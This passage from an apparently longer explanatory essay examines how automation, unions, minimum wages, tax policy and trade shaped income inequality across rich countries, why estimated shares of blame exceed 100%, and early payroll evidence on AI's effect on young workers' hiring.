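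None of this shows that lobbyists wrote the tax code to favour machines. Congress introduced the faster deductions in 2002 to stimulate the economy and expanded them in 2008 for the same reason. Stimulus cannot explain why they are now permanent, but lobbying might, and so might some people's sincere belief that such deductions help workers. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, argued that taxing machinery more heavily would significantly lower wage growth.

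### Do unions speed up automation?

Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries with higher rents automated more. They also cite research in which labour-market reforms that raised wages led to more automation, and an older study in which higher-paying plants went on to adopt more automation technology. This is reasonable evidence that high labour costs encourage automation, but none of it isolates the effect of unions, and higher-paying plants may have other reasons to automate.

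If unions encourage automation by raising pay, their decline should have slowed it. Katz makes this point about worker power in general, and thinks its loss could have offset the growing tax advantage of machines. Automation could still have spread because machines were improving and getting cheaper. Firms also had the most to gain from automating the highest-rent jobs first, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find suggestive evidence that rent losses were greatest early in the period.

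Employers' power, like workers' power, can lead to wasteful automation. If hiring one more person at about $20 an hour costs a firm with monopsony power $25 an hour, the firm will choose a machine that costs $23 an hour, even though a worker would have done the job for little more than $20. Weakening unions does not necessarily prevent wasteful automation, because it may increase employers' monopsony power.

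The minimum wage may influence which tasks firms automate. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model (*Automation and Polarization*, 2026), firms can leave the simplest tasks to low-paid people and use machines for moderately complex ones. Firms do this when low-skilled labour is cheap and machines for simple tasks are relatively expensive, and a minimum wage makes it less likely. The model implies that the falling minimum wage of the 1980s could have directed machines towards jobs in the middle of the pay scale, but no one has measured this effect.

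### Who chooses what to invent?

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people choose which kinds of machine to invent, as well as which existing ones to use, and that those with power over what gets invented tend to favour their own interests and ideas.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use aircraft maintenance to illustrate the choice between automating expertise and extending it. An airline could use a system that guides an untrained person through every step, or one that suggests tests to a qualified mechanic, who then decides what to do. Either might keep planes flying at lower cost, but the first would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless and the second would make it more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues think developers favour the first kind for two reasons. Leading firms expect to earn more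 from it, and many computer scientists regard a machine that exceeds all human abilities as their field's highest goal.

Worker rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, could help explain why automating expertise is so profitable. If a worker is paid $27 and $7 of that is rent, a firm that replaces the worker with a machine no longer pays the $7, whereas a tool that helps the worker do more is worth buying only for the extra output. The inventor of the replacement machine can therefore charge for saving the firm $7, even though that saving is not a gain to society as a whole.

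The history of technology gives this view some support. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that in the four decades after the Second World War, new technology automated less work than it has since and did more to make workers productive, for example by creating new tasks for them. Heavier taxes on equipment may have been one reason. But engineers in 1960 also had no cheap computers to automate offices, so the comparison cannot show that they would have chosen differently from later engineers if they had had the same options.

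Engineering limits are a serious objection to the whole argument. For decades, computers could do only what programmers could write as explicit rules, which suited bookkeeping and welding much better than teaching or nursing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of rents cannot answer this objection because it takes what machines can do as given. It shows that firms favoured automating some feasible tasks over others, but there is much less evidence on whether inventors could have developed more helpful tools at a similar cost.

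Global competition may leave firms even less choice. If a foreign rival uses the $24 machine, a firm that keeps its $27 workers may lose its customers, and those workers would then lose their jobs and their $7 anyway. Installing the machine might save the jobs of colleagues whose work it cannot do. Katz cites evidence from France that automation significantly increased employment, even for less-skilled workers, in industries that faced international competition. The study found no such increase in other industries, and supermarkets face little pressure from foreign competition to install self-checkout machines.

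## Countries with the same technology and different inequality

Income inequality has grown by different amounts in France, Japan and the United States, even though firms in all three countries can buy the same robots and software, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Top 1 Percent in International and Historical Perspective* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013). From 1980 to 2007, the top 1%'s share of income rose by about 135% in the United States and Britain, 105% in Australia and 76% in Canada. In continental Europe and Japan, it rose so little that it stayed near its late-1940s level. Alvaredo and colleagues conclude that policies and institutions must play a key role, because technology and productivity developed similarly in all these countries.

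Comparing countries shows only that technology cannot be the whole cause of inequality. Even that conclusion holds only if the countries used the technology in similar ways and had workforces that it would have affected similarly.

### Six countries since 1980

The table combines estimates for 1980 and 2010 reported by the World Economic Forum (2016), income shares for 2024 from the *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025), and robot numbers from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

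| | Top 1% share, 1980 to 2010 (older series) | Top 1% share, 2024 | Bottom 50% share, 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8% to 18% | 20.7% | 13.4% | 307 |
| Britain | 6% to 15% | 12.9% | 21.4% | no figure |
| France | 8% to 9% | 11.8% | 20.4% | under 294 |
| Germany | 10% to 11% | 13.2% | 19.1% | 449 |
| Sweden | 4% to 7% | 9.4% | 25.4% | 377 |
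| Japan | no figure | 12.6% | 18.6% | 446 |

The older series cannot be compared with the 2024 figures, so the table does not show that Britain's top share fell after 2010. The 2024 shares measure income before income tax but after pensions and unemployment benefits. The Japanese figures are the least certain, because Japan scores 6 out of 20 on the report's index of data transparency and the other five countries score at least 13.

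*Why is Europe More Equal than the United States?* (Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin, 2020) provides consistent data on the incomes of the bottom half in 26 European countries. In 1980 the poorer half of Americans received about 20% of national income, two percentage points less than in Western and Northern Europe. By 2017 the American share was under 12%, while the European share was still 20%. Over that period, the income of the poorest fifth of Americans fell by 1.1% a year, while that of the poorest fifth of Western Europeans grew by 0.7% a year.

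The United States is the outlier at both the top and the bottom of the income distribution, but how the other countries compare depends on the measure. The share of income going to the top rose much more in Britain than in Germany, yet Britain's poorer half now receives a larger share than Germany's. Japan's top 1% receives a far smaller share than America's, but its top 10% receives 43% of income, close to the American 47%.

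The comparison is also most striking for the top 1%, whose incomes technology never explained well. The incomes of the bottom half of Americans are a more serious problem for theories of automation and skill demand than the pay of American chief executives.

### Before and after taxes

Europe's governments tax and spend more than America's. In reports from 2008 and 2011, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took roughly the view that this redistribution might explain why Europe is less unequal. Blanchet and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that taxes and transfers gave the poorer half of Americans a net 6% of national income in 2017, compared with about 4% for the poorer half in Western and Northern Europe.

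European governments collect 47% of national income, against 28% in the United States. But about 14 points of the European total come from indirect taxes such as VAT, twice the American level. These taxes take a larger share of poorer people's income because poorer people spend more of what they earn. The OECD's figures left out both these taxes and public services such as health care. They also came from surveys, which miss more top income in the United States than in Europe.

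The effect of these choices shows up in the gap between the American and European top 10% shares, in percentage points:

| What counts as income | Gap before taxes and transfers | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers only | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Surveys corrected with tax records | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| All national income | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| All national income, with pensions and unemployment benefits counted before tax | 11.4 | 6.7 |

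In the surveys, redistribution accounts for 2.1 of the 4.7 points in the after-tax gap, or 45%. In the last row, it instead narrows the gap by 41%.

People's Policy Project's *The Trouble with Analyzing Redistribution* (2022) objects to counting old-age, disability and unemployment benefits as income before tax. The choice matters because a retired French teacher living on a state pension has no earnings, so the pension looks like a large amount of redistribution if it counts as a transfer, and like deferred pay if it counts as income before tax. Redistribution still narrows the gap in the third row, where pensions count as transfers, but by 17% instead of 41%.

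The think tank also criticises Blanchet and colleagues for assigning public services mostly in proportion to income. When they divide these services equally per person instead, the net transfer to the poorer half rises to about 11% of national income in the United States and to between 5% and 10% in European countries. Medical care also costs more in the United States, so valuing public health insurance at cost overstates what poor Americans get from it. The claim that America redistributes more is therefore much less certain than the claim that most of the gap already exists before taxes.

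Estimates of how far the American and European top shares diverged after taxes depend on disputed American data. Blanchet and colleagues find that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers rose from 7% to 9% in Europe between 1980 and 2017, and from 9% to 16% in the United States. If Auten and Splinter are right that the American share has risen by only about one point since 1960, the contrast largely disappears, unless their methods would also reduce the European increase.

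Incomes before tax come from wages, profits and rents, so they reflect unions and minimum wages but also schooling and technology. In an article for the LSE, Blanchet and colleagues credit Europe's more equal access to education and health care, its unions and its labour regulation for its lower inequality before tax. Their accounts show where the gap arises, but not how much each of these causes contributes. The researchers estimate that lower top tax rates explain only a small part of the gap.

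### Did they use the same technology?

Germany, Japan and Sweden all have more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States. *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) still ranked Germany third in the world. If robots alone drove inequality, it should have risen most in these countries.

But countries buy robots for different reasons. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo find that countries with ageing workforces adopt more robots because they run short of middle-aged people for manual factory work. A robot that replaces a retiring welder displaces nobody. Robots are also only one technology, and office software may have affected more people. Firms with access to the same technology can also use it differently. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that American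 multinationals in Europe got more productivity out of their computers than other firms there, which they linked to American ways of managing staff.

Institutions may also affect which technology firms choose. Acemoglu's *Cross-Country Inequality Trends* (2003) argues that high wage floors encourage firms to make less-skilled workers more productive. Suppose a tool costs €3 an hour and raises a worker's hourly output by €4. If a union contract has already set pay above what the worker could otherwise bargain for, pay stays the same and the firm keeps €1. If the worker can instead bargain for half of any extra output, the firm pays €2 more in wages and loses €1, so it doesn't buy the tool. If Acemoglu's argument is right, Europe and America did use different technology, partly because their institutions differed.

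### Skills and what they pay

Europe might also be more equal because its workers are more equally skilled. Years of schooling are a poor measure of skill, since students learn more in a year of school in some countries than in others. In the mid-1990s, several governments gave samples of adults the same reading and arithmetic tests, so skills could be compared directly.

Devroye and Freeman (2001) used these tests in *Does Inequality in Skills Explain Inequality in Earnings Across Advanced Countries?* and found that unequal skills explained only about 7% of the differences in earnings inequality between countries. Pay varied more among Americans with nearly the same scores than among all European workers. Blau and Kahn (2005) likewise found that America's wider spread of scores contributed to its higher wage inequality, but considerably less than the larger premium its employers paid for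 skill.

That price could still reflect the scarcity of skills, as in the race between education and technology. Using the same tests, Leuven, Oosterbeek and van Ophem (2004) compared the supply of each skill group with the demand for it. This comparison could explain about a third of the differences between countries in relative pay, so the supply of skills matters, but most of the variation is left unexplained.

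A later round of tests also points to institutions. *Returns to Skills Around the World* (Hanushek and colleagues, 2015) compared 23 countries. Workers whose numeracy was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average scorer and someone who scores above 84% of people, earned 28% more in the United States but only 12% to 15% more in the Nordic countries. This premium was smaller where unions were stronger and employment protection was stricter. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is only 23 countries and they differ in many other ways.

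### Lower pay or fewer jobs

In 1994 Paul Krugman suggested that technology had caused both American inequality and European unemployment by reducing demand for less-skilled workers everywhere. Their pay fell in America, while in Europe wage floors kept their pay up and priced some of them out of work. Wage data, which leave out people without jobs, would then make Europe look more equal than it was.

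Card, Kramarz and Lemieux (1999) tested this by following age and education groups in the United States, Canada and France through the 1980s. The relative pay of less-skilled workers fell in the United States, fell more slowly in Canada and did not fall in France. If Krugman was right, their employment should have suffered most in France, but it changed similarly in all three countries. Puhani (2008) compared Germany with the United States, separating Germans with and without apprenticeship training, and did find support for Krugman's idea. The trade-off therefore probably exists in some places but does not explain the French case.

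The figures for the bottom 50% include adults without work, so unemployment does not remove people from them. Europe's poorer half still receives a larger share of income, although that share includes unemployment benefits and pensions.

### Institutions that respond to technology

Technology may have weakened the institutions that limit pay inequality. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023) argues that the assembly line made semi-skilled workers essential to industry, which raised their pay and made mass democracy easier for owners of capital to accept. Information technology made much of that work redundant and strained the political consensus that the work had supported.

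Technology could also break up unions. If computers raise what engineers could earn on their own, engineers have less reason to accept a joint contract that holds down their pay to raise labourers' pay. In 1983, Sweden's engineering employers and metalworkers' union left the country's central wage agreement and made their own. Comparisons between countries that treat such changes as purely institutional may understate technology's role.

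However, if all rich countries had the same computers, computers alone cannot explain why these institutions weakened more in some than in others. Boix also rejects determinism and argues that governments in rich countries have considerable room to choose how they respond.

### Where inequality rose anyway

Inequality also rose in countries with strong unions and generous welfare states. Blanchet and colleagues find that the top 10%'s share rose by 9 percentage points in Germany between 1980 and 2017, against almost 14 in the United States, while it barely changed in France, Spain or Austria. In Northern Europe, the incomes of the top 1% grew by 3.2% a year, nearly as fast as the American rate of 3.3%. The top 1%'s share rose less in Northern Europe mainly because everyone else's income grew faster there than in the United States.

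The timing of the rise in German wage inequality supports both explanations. In *Revisiting the German Wage Structure*, Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg (2009) found that West German pay gaps widened only in the upper half of the distribution in the 1980s, but in both halves in the 1990s. They attribute the widening in the upper half to technology, as in America, and the widening in the lower half mostly to changes in labour supply and institutions.

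Simple institutional explanations fit the cross-country data no better than simple technological ones. Kenworthy finds almost no correlation (−0.11) between changes in union membership and in the top 1%'s share from 1979 to 2019. Most other rich countries with data also deregulated finance more than the United States did. But union membership is a crude measure, since collective agreements set minimum terms for nearly all French workers even though few belong to a union. Institutions that compress wages also don't necessarily spread wealth. The top 10% own 68% of household wealth in Sweden and 70% in the United States.

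Comparing countries cannot explain the part of the rise in inequality that they share. The top 10%'s share rose by about 14 points in the United States and 5 in Western Europe. Any force that had the same effect in both places does not contribute to the 9-point difference. Technology could have caused all of the shared 5 points or none of them, since most rich countries also cut top taxes and opened up to trade. Its effect could even exceed 5 points if European institutions held back a larger rise. If a wage floor in France prevented a fall in pay that computers caused in America, the American fall required both the computers and the lack of a floor.

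Comparing the effects of robots in the United States and Germany gets closer to an answer. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment and wages fell in American areas more exposed to robots. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), a similar study of Germany from 1994 to 2014, Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment. Most factory workers stayed with their employers, many in new occupations. The lost factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have entered, and new service jobs offset these losses. German labour institutions may explain the difference, but so may the strength of German manufacturing, which was better able to keep its workers. Even in Germany, labour's share of income fell in the regions more exposed to robots.

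## Why the estimated shares of blame do not add up

Economists attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of American workers to automation. They attribute up to 37% of the growth in one pay gap to weaker unions, and about two thirds of the growth in another to the minimum wage. Mishel and Bivens attribute three quarters of the median worker's lost ground to policy and employers' practices. These shares add up to more than 200%, but they could all be roughly right, because they are shares of different gaps and because two causes that work together can each be responsible for most of the same rise.

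### Adding up the institutional causes

Mishel and Bivens made the most complete attempt to add up the institutional causes. From 1979 to 2017, American output per hour, after allowing for worn-out equipment, grew by 56%, while the median worker's hourly pay and benefits grew by 13%, from $20.48 to $23.15. They calculate that pay would have reached $33.10 if it had kept up with productivity.

They attribute 10.0 points of the 43-point difference in growth to excess unemployment, 7.9 to weaker unions and 5.6 to globalisation, which together account for 55% of the difference. They attribute another 9.2 points, or 21%, to powerful buyers, subcontracting, non-compete agreements, lost overtime pay and employers who misclassify staff as independent contractors. The remaining 24% is unexplained.

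The unemployment figure is the largest and depends most on a judgement. Unemployment averaged 6.3%, which was 0.8 points above the rate that Mishel and Bivens consider compatible with stable inflation. They assume that each extra point of unemployment slows the median worker's annual wage growth by 0.4 points, the low end of the available estimates. Over 38 years, this gives

0.8 × 0.4 × 38 = 12.2%

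They then lower the result to 10.0% because wages have responded less to unemployment since 2008. With a target of 5.0% instead of 5.5%, the effect would be 18.3%, and the explained share of the whole gap would rise from 76% to 95%. They acknowledge that estimates of the right target are notoriously imprecise. They also treat each year's gain in pay as permanent, although employers might have recovered some of it later through smaller raises.

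The other figures come from various sources. The union figure comes from an unpublished run of Fortin and colleagues' model for men and women together, and includes the uncertain effect on non-union pay. The trade figure comes from an earlier estimate by Bivens that imports from low-wage countries lowered the pay of workers without a four-year degree by about 5.6%. Mishel and Bivens check this against a result from David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, which implies that each $1,000 of such imports per worker lowers wages by 0.7%. Imports were about $8,000 per worker in 2016, which again gives 5.6%. Some of the smaller figures are little more than educated guesses. For overtime, for example, Mishel and Bivens assume that a third of middle earners lost 1% of their pay, which lowers the average by 0.3%.

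Mishel and Bivens argue that automation had no effect after 1995, but they make no estimate for 1979 to 1995. That missing estimate counts as zero in the total, so some of the unexplained 24% could be due to automation.

The $33.10 also seems to be a slip. Pay of $20.48 that grows by 56% reaches $31.95. Mishel and Bivens appear to have added 43% to the 2017 wage, although the 43 points are a percentage of the 1979 wage. The true shortfall is $8.80 an hour, or 38% of 2017 pay. They mostly express each cause's effect as a percentage of 2017 pay, so the total should be compared with 38%, and the causes then explain 86% of the gap instead of 76%. The correction helps their case, but it matters less than the choice of unemployment target.

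A more basic weakness is that the estimated shares come from separate studies, so adding them can count the same lost pay twice. About 40% of the decline in unions between 1979 and 2017 had happened by 1984, and those first years included a deep recession. If the recession closed unionised factories, lower unemployment would have saved some union jobs, and the pay lost with those jobs may be counted under both unemployment and the decline in unions.

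Mishel and Bivens concede that interactions are hard to account for. They also expect some double counting between subcontracting and powerful buyers, but think that causes they could not measure probably offset it. Their answer on the overlap between unions and trade is better. The loss of manufacturing jobs explains perhaps 15% to 20% of the decline in unions, which also lost ground in construction, supermarkets and hotels, where imports hardly compete. A fifth of the union effect is only about 1.6 points, so this overlap cannot change the total much.

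Even a perfect total would not measure political capture, because Mishel and Bivens do not address the political support behind the policies.

### Different gaps and different years

The main estimates look less contradictory when the table also shows what each of them explains:

| Cause | What it helps explain | Workers and years | Share explained | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Pay gaps between 500 groups | All, 1980–2016 | 52% | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
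| Weaker unions | Gap between the 90th percentile and the median | Men, 1979–2017 | 20% directly, 37% with spillovers | Fortin and colleagues |
| Lower minimum wage | Gap between the median and the 10th percentile | Women, 1979–2017 | About 67% | Fortin and colleagues |
| Lower minimum wage | Gap between the median and the 10th percentile | Women, 1979–1989 | 40–55% | Autor, Manning and Smith |
| Lower minimum wage | College premium | All, 1979–1989 | About a third | Vogel |
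| Unemployment, unions and trade | Gap between productivity and median pay | All, 1979–2017 | 55% | Mishel and Bivens |
| Other policies and employers' practices | Gap between productivity and median pay | All, 1979–2017 | 21% | Mishel and Bivens |

The same loss of pay can widen several of these gaps. Suppose many male machinists without degrees lose union jobs that paid $30 an hour and find non-union jobs at $22. Average pay then falls for men without degrees, which widens the gaps between groups. If enough of these machinists earned near the median, the gap between high-paid and middle-paid men also widens, as does the gap between productivity and median pay.

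A cause can also explain most of one gap and none of another. The minimum wage accounts for about two thirds of the growth in the gap between low-paid and median women, but Mishel and Bivens count its effect as zero in their account of median pay because its effects probably do not reach that far up the pay scale. A writer could therefore fairly attribute two thirds of the rise in inequality to the minimum wage, or none of it, depending on which gap they mean.

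Even for a single gap, a share can exceed 100% if something else narrowed the gap. For men and women together, the gap between the median and the 10th percentile grew by 9.1 log points from 1979 to 2017. Mishel and Bivens report that the falling minimum wage added 13.8 log points, or about 150% of the actual growth. Without that fall, the gap would have shrunk by 4.7 log points.

### Causes that work together

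Shares of the same gap can also add up to more than 100% when one cause strengthens another. Suppose a company employs engineers and packers. If new software raises the engineers' pay by 4% while a union contract protects the packers' pay, the gap between them grows by 4 points. If the union weakens and there is no new software, the packers lose 2% and the gap grows by 2 points. If both happen, the engineers gain 4% and the packers lose 6%, because the software can partly replace them and no contract protects them, so the gap grows by 10 points. Without the software, the gap would have grown by 8 points less, and with a strong union, by 6 points less, so the two causes' shares are 80% and 60%.

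Without the software, the gap would have grown by 2 points instead of 10, so removing the technology would eliminate 80% of the rise. With a strong union, the gap would have grown by 4 points, so reversing the institutional change would eliminate 60%. Both percentages are correct, but they add up to 140% because 4 of the 10 points required both causes and are counted in each calculation.

To get shares that add up to 100%, economists often remove the causes one after the other. The result then depends on the order, so they may average over all the possible orders, a method known as the Shapley decomposition:

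| Order of removal | Points due to technology | Points due to institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, then institutions | 8 | 2 |
| Institutions, then technology | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Averaging attributes 60% of the rise to technology and 40% to institutions. This split is a convention, because averaging gives each cause half of the 4 points that needed both, and nothing in the payroll shows that half is the right fraction. Dividing those points in proportion to what each cause does alone would give 67% and 33%.

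The split can also depend on how finely researchers divide the causes. Suppose the institutional change consists of a weaker union and a lower minimum wage, each of which adds 1 point alone, and that the packers lose the extra 4% only if both protections are gone. Averaging over every order of the three causes gives technology a third of the shared 4 points instead of half. Its share drops from 60% to 53%, although everyone's pay is the same in both calculations.

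Real estimates have this problem too. DiNardo and colleagues' estimate for unions rose by half when they changed the order of their steps. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 points to automation, including 10 from lost rents, but those losses required both a machine and whatever had raised the pay. They compare their result with an older study by John Bound and George Johnson, who attributed 10% to 20% of the changes in pay between groups from 1979 to 1988 to lost rents. But Bound and Johnson counted lost rents from every cause separately, while Acemoglu and Restrepo count only those they trace to automation and include them in automation's share.

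Causes can overlap as well as reinforce each other. Suppose a factory could cut its packers' jobs by buying robots, and could cut many of the same jobs by moving to a state with weaker unions. If each change alone widens a pay gap by 7 points and both together widen it by 10, undoing either one removes only 3 points, or 30% of the rise. The two shares add up to 60%, and the missing 40% reflects the overlap rather than a third cause. Overlap could also account for some of the 24% that Mishel and Bivens leave unexplained.

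Most practical questions can be answered without a single split of the blame. A government that can strengthen unions but cannot uninvent software needs to know that stronger unions would have prevented 6 of the 10 points in the example of the engineers and packers. Someone predicting the effect of new software where unions are already weak needs the 8 points that software adds there, because its average contribution of 6 would be too low.

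### Trade with China

Some causes combine technology and politics. Trade with China grew partly because container ships and better communications made it cheap to run a supply chain across an ocean. It also grew because China opened its economy and because the US Congress voted in 2000 to make China's normal tariff rates permanent. Until then those rates had come up for renewal every year, so a company thinking of moving production to China had to allow for the risk of a sudden jump in tariffs.

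Much of the trade probably needed both kinds of change, cheaper shipping and lower tariffs, because either high shipping costs or a prohibitive tariff can keep most goods out. Trade can also weaken institutions. Mishel and Bivens argue that globalisation gave employers a better fallback in bargaining, since a company that can credibly threaten to move abroad can hold down pay without importing anything.

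They accept that better transport and communications, together with political change abroad, would probably have slowed most Americans' wage growth whatever the US government did. But they argue that American policy made the damage much worse by giving the losers little compensation, tolerating exchange rates that led to large trade deficits, and protecting company profits in trade agreements better than workers' bargaining power. The argument is reasonable, but their 5.6% measures the effect of all trade with low-wage countries, not just the part that better policy would have prevented, and they count all of it as policy. Leaving trade out lowers the share of the gap they explain from 76% to 63%.

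Economists can sometimes isolate the effect of a particular trade policy. In 2000, Congress voted to remove the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods. The possible increase had been much larger for some products than for others, and Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that employment afterwards fell more in the American industries where the threat had been larger. Their comparison helps show how the vote affected employment in a world that already had container ships, but not how container ships would have affected employment without the vote.

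Trade's effect also changed over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that George Borjas and Valerie Ramey estimated that trade raised the college premium by just 1.3 to 2.6 log points between 1976 and 1990, with 15% to 33% of the effect coming from the loss of jobs that paid rents. Most economists in the early 1990s thought trade had little effect on wages, and for those years they may have been right. Imports from Mexico and China grew rapidly only later, so an estimate for 1976 to 1990 is little help in judging trade's effect in 2010.

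### Studying both causes at once

A better study would measure one outcome for the same workers over the same years in four situations: with neither change, with new technology alone, with weaker institutions alone, and with both. In the example of the engineers and packers, the gap grows by 0, 4, 2 and 10 points. With all four numbers, readers can see how much each cause adds with or without the other, and they don't need to agree on how to divide the blame.

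Suppose a new machine suits only some industries, and only some states have weakened their union laws. Researchers could compare the machine's effect on the pay gap in the two sets of states. If it widens the gap by 4 points where unions stayed strong and by 8 where they weakened, the extra 4 points are the interaction. Since high union pay can encourage automation, the machines would need to spread for a reason unrelated to union pay, such as a fall in their world price. The researchers would also have to follow workers who lost their jobs.

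Such a study would need a lot of data, since even Fortin and colleagues' simpler test of right-to-work laws gave imprecise results. Comparisons between states also miss effects that reach every state, such as lower prices or greater competition for jobs when displaced workers move elsewhere.

Estimating nationwide effects requires a model of the whole labour market in which several causes operate at once. In *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?* (2023), Haanwinckel uses such a model for Brazil from 1998 to 2012. The model includes rising education, changes in employers' demand for labour and the federal minimum wage. Firms have some power over wages, and some pay more than others for the same worker. The model has to match employment, pay gaps between and within education groups, the contribution of better-paying firms to inequality, and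 the tendency of high-wage workers to join those firms. An explanation that fits one of these facts but contradicts another will fit badly overall.

With such a model, a researcher can remove any cause, alone or with others, and see how the same outcomes change. The answers still depend on the model's assumptions. As a check, Haanwinckel compares regional statistics from real data with the same statistics from the model's simulated data. An American version would need to include automation, unions and the minimum wage, and to let the extra pay in good jobs shrink as unions decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo keep this extra pay fixed in their model, so they cannot estimate how the decline of unions changed the effect of automation.

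## What AI has done to incomes and wealth so far

So far, AI has raised share prices far more than it has changed pay. Investors' hopes for AI profits have added trillions of dollars to the value of American companies, and those companies have spent hundreds of billions on data centres. AI has probably made it harder for young people to get a first office job, but it has had no visible effect on total employment. Higher share prices, spending on data centres and the difficulty of getting a first job could all widen the K, but only the last involves machines taking over people's work.

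### Fewer openings for beginners

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, including only firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

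Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10% in the other three. The widely quoted figure of 19% compares the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so 19% is not the share of exposed jobs that AI eliminated. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

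Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing the ones they had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand Claude whole tasks, and showed no such pattern where they mainly use it as a helper. Task displacement would produce that difference, while higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously.

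Education is the main reason to doubt that AI has held back young workers' employment, which grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 9 points and is barely distinguishable from zero. If the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, the unadjusted comparison overstates AI's effect. But if AI is good at the things people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of its real effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that AI played a part. The researchers call their results descriptive rather than causal.

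France shows a similar pattern in permanent hires. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. The study used official records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. A language model rated each occupation's exposure, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact that the work requires. Employers now make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in exposed occupations. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

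The French gap in hiring is about 21 percentage points, which looks much like the American 19%. But the French figure counts new contracts, whereas the American one counts people in jobs. Departures fell in France as well, and the lower half of the table applies the changes to an imaginary firm with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 a year:

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
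|---|---|---|
| Change in permanent hires, ages 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Change in departures, ages 21–29 | −23% | −6% |
| New hires a year at the firm | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| New departures a year at the firm | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Change in young staff a year | −1.0 | −0.3 |

A large gap in hiring can therefore coincide with a small gap in employment. Bergeaud and colleagues find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Their hiring data also leave out temporary contracts, which some employers may have used instead.

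Studies of whole workforces find smaller effects. In Canada, employment grew in both exposed and unexposed occupations between November 2022 and December 2025, though generally more slowly for younger and less educated employees. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no significant general fall in the hiring of recent American graduates, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA devait frapper durement les jeunes diplômés* (2026). Exposed occupations could still have hired fewer of these graduates, since some will have found other work. 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change the sample's total employment.

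The ADP sample also has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the American economy as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far. One reason is that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In France, two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees use generative AI, but only 31% of the firms using it told Genre and Parpais (2026) that they had already seen productivity gains.

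AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners, though by less than 19%. If so, it is affecting different people than earlier automation did. The workers who lost the most tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016 were nearly all men without degrees, whereas the jobs exposed to AI today are more likely to require a degree. Employers in France and the United States both adjusted mainly by hiring less, even though the two countries have very different rules on dismissing staff. This suggests a common cause, which could be AI or the rise in interest rates after the pandemic.

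### Pay gaps within an occupation

AI could also make pay more equal by helping weaker workers catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff at a software company as they received an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff solved about 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices solved about a third more, while the most experienced workers hardly improved. The assistant was trained on the best workers' conversations, so its suggestions passed some of their skill on to beginners. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT similarly narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger professionals on writing tasks.

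Suppose a novice solves two problems an hour and a veteran solves three. If the assistant raises only the novice's output by a third, the veteran's lead falls from 50% to about 12%. The pay gap would narrow by as much if the company paid per problem solved, but on fixed salaries it would not change, at least at first. The studies measured output rather than pay.

These studies also date from 2020 to 2023, when models mostly suggested text for a person to use. Today's systems can often complete the whole task, so a company may not need the novice. The payroll data, which run to mid-2026, suggest that AI now favours experienced workers. Where people mainly use AI as a helper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find faster employment growth among workers over 40 but no clear gain for the youngest. They also find that employers have changed how many people they employ rather than base pay.

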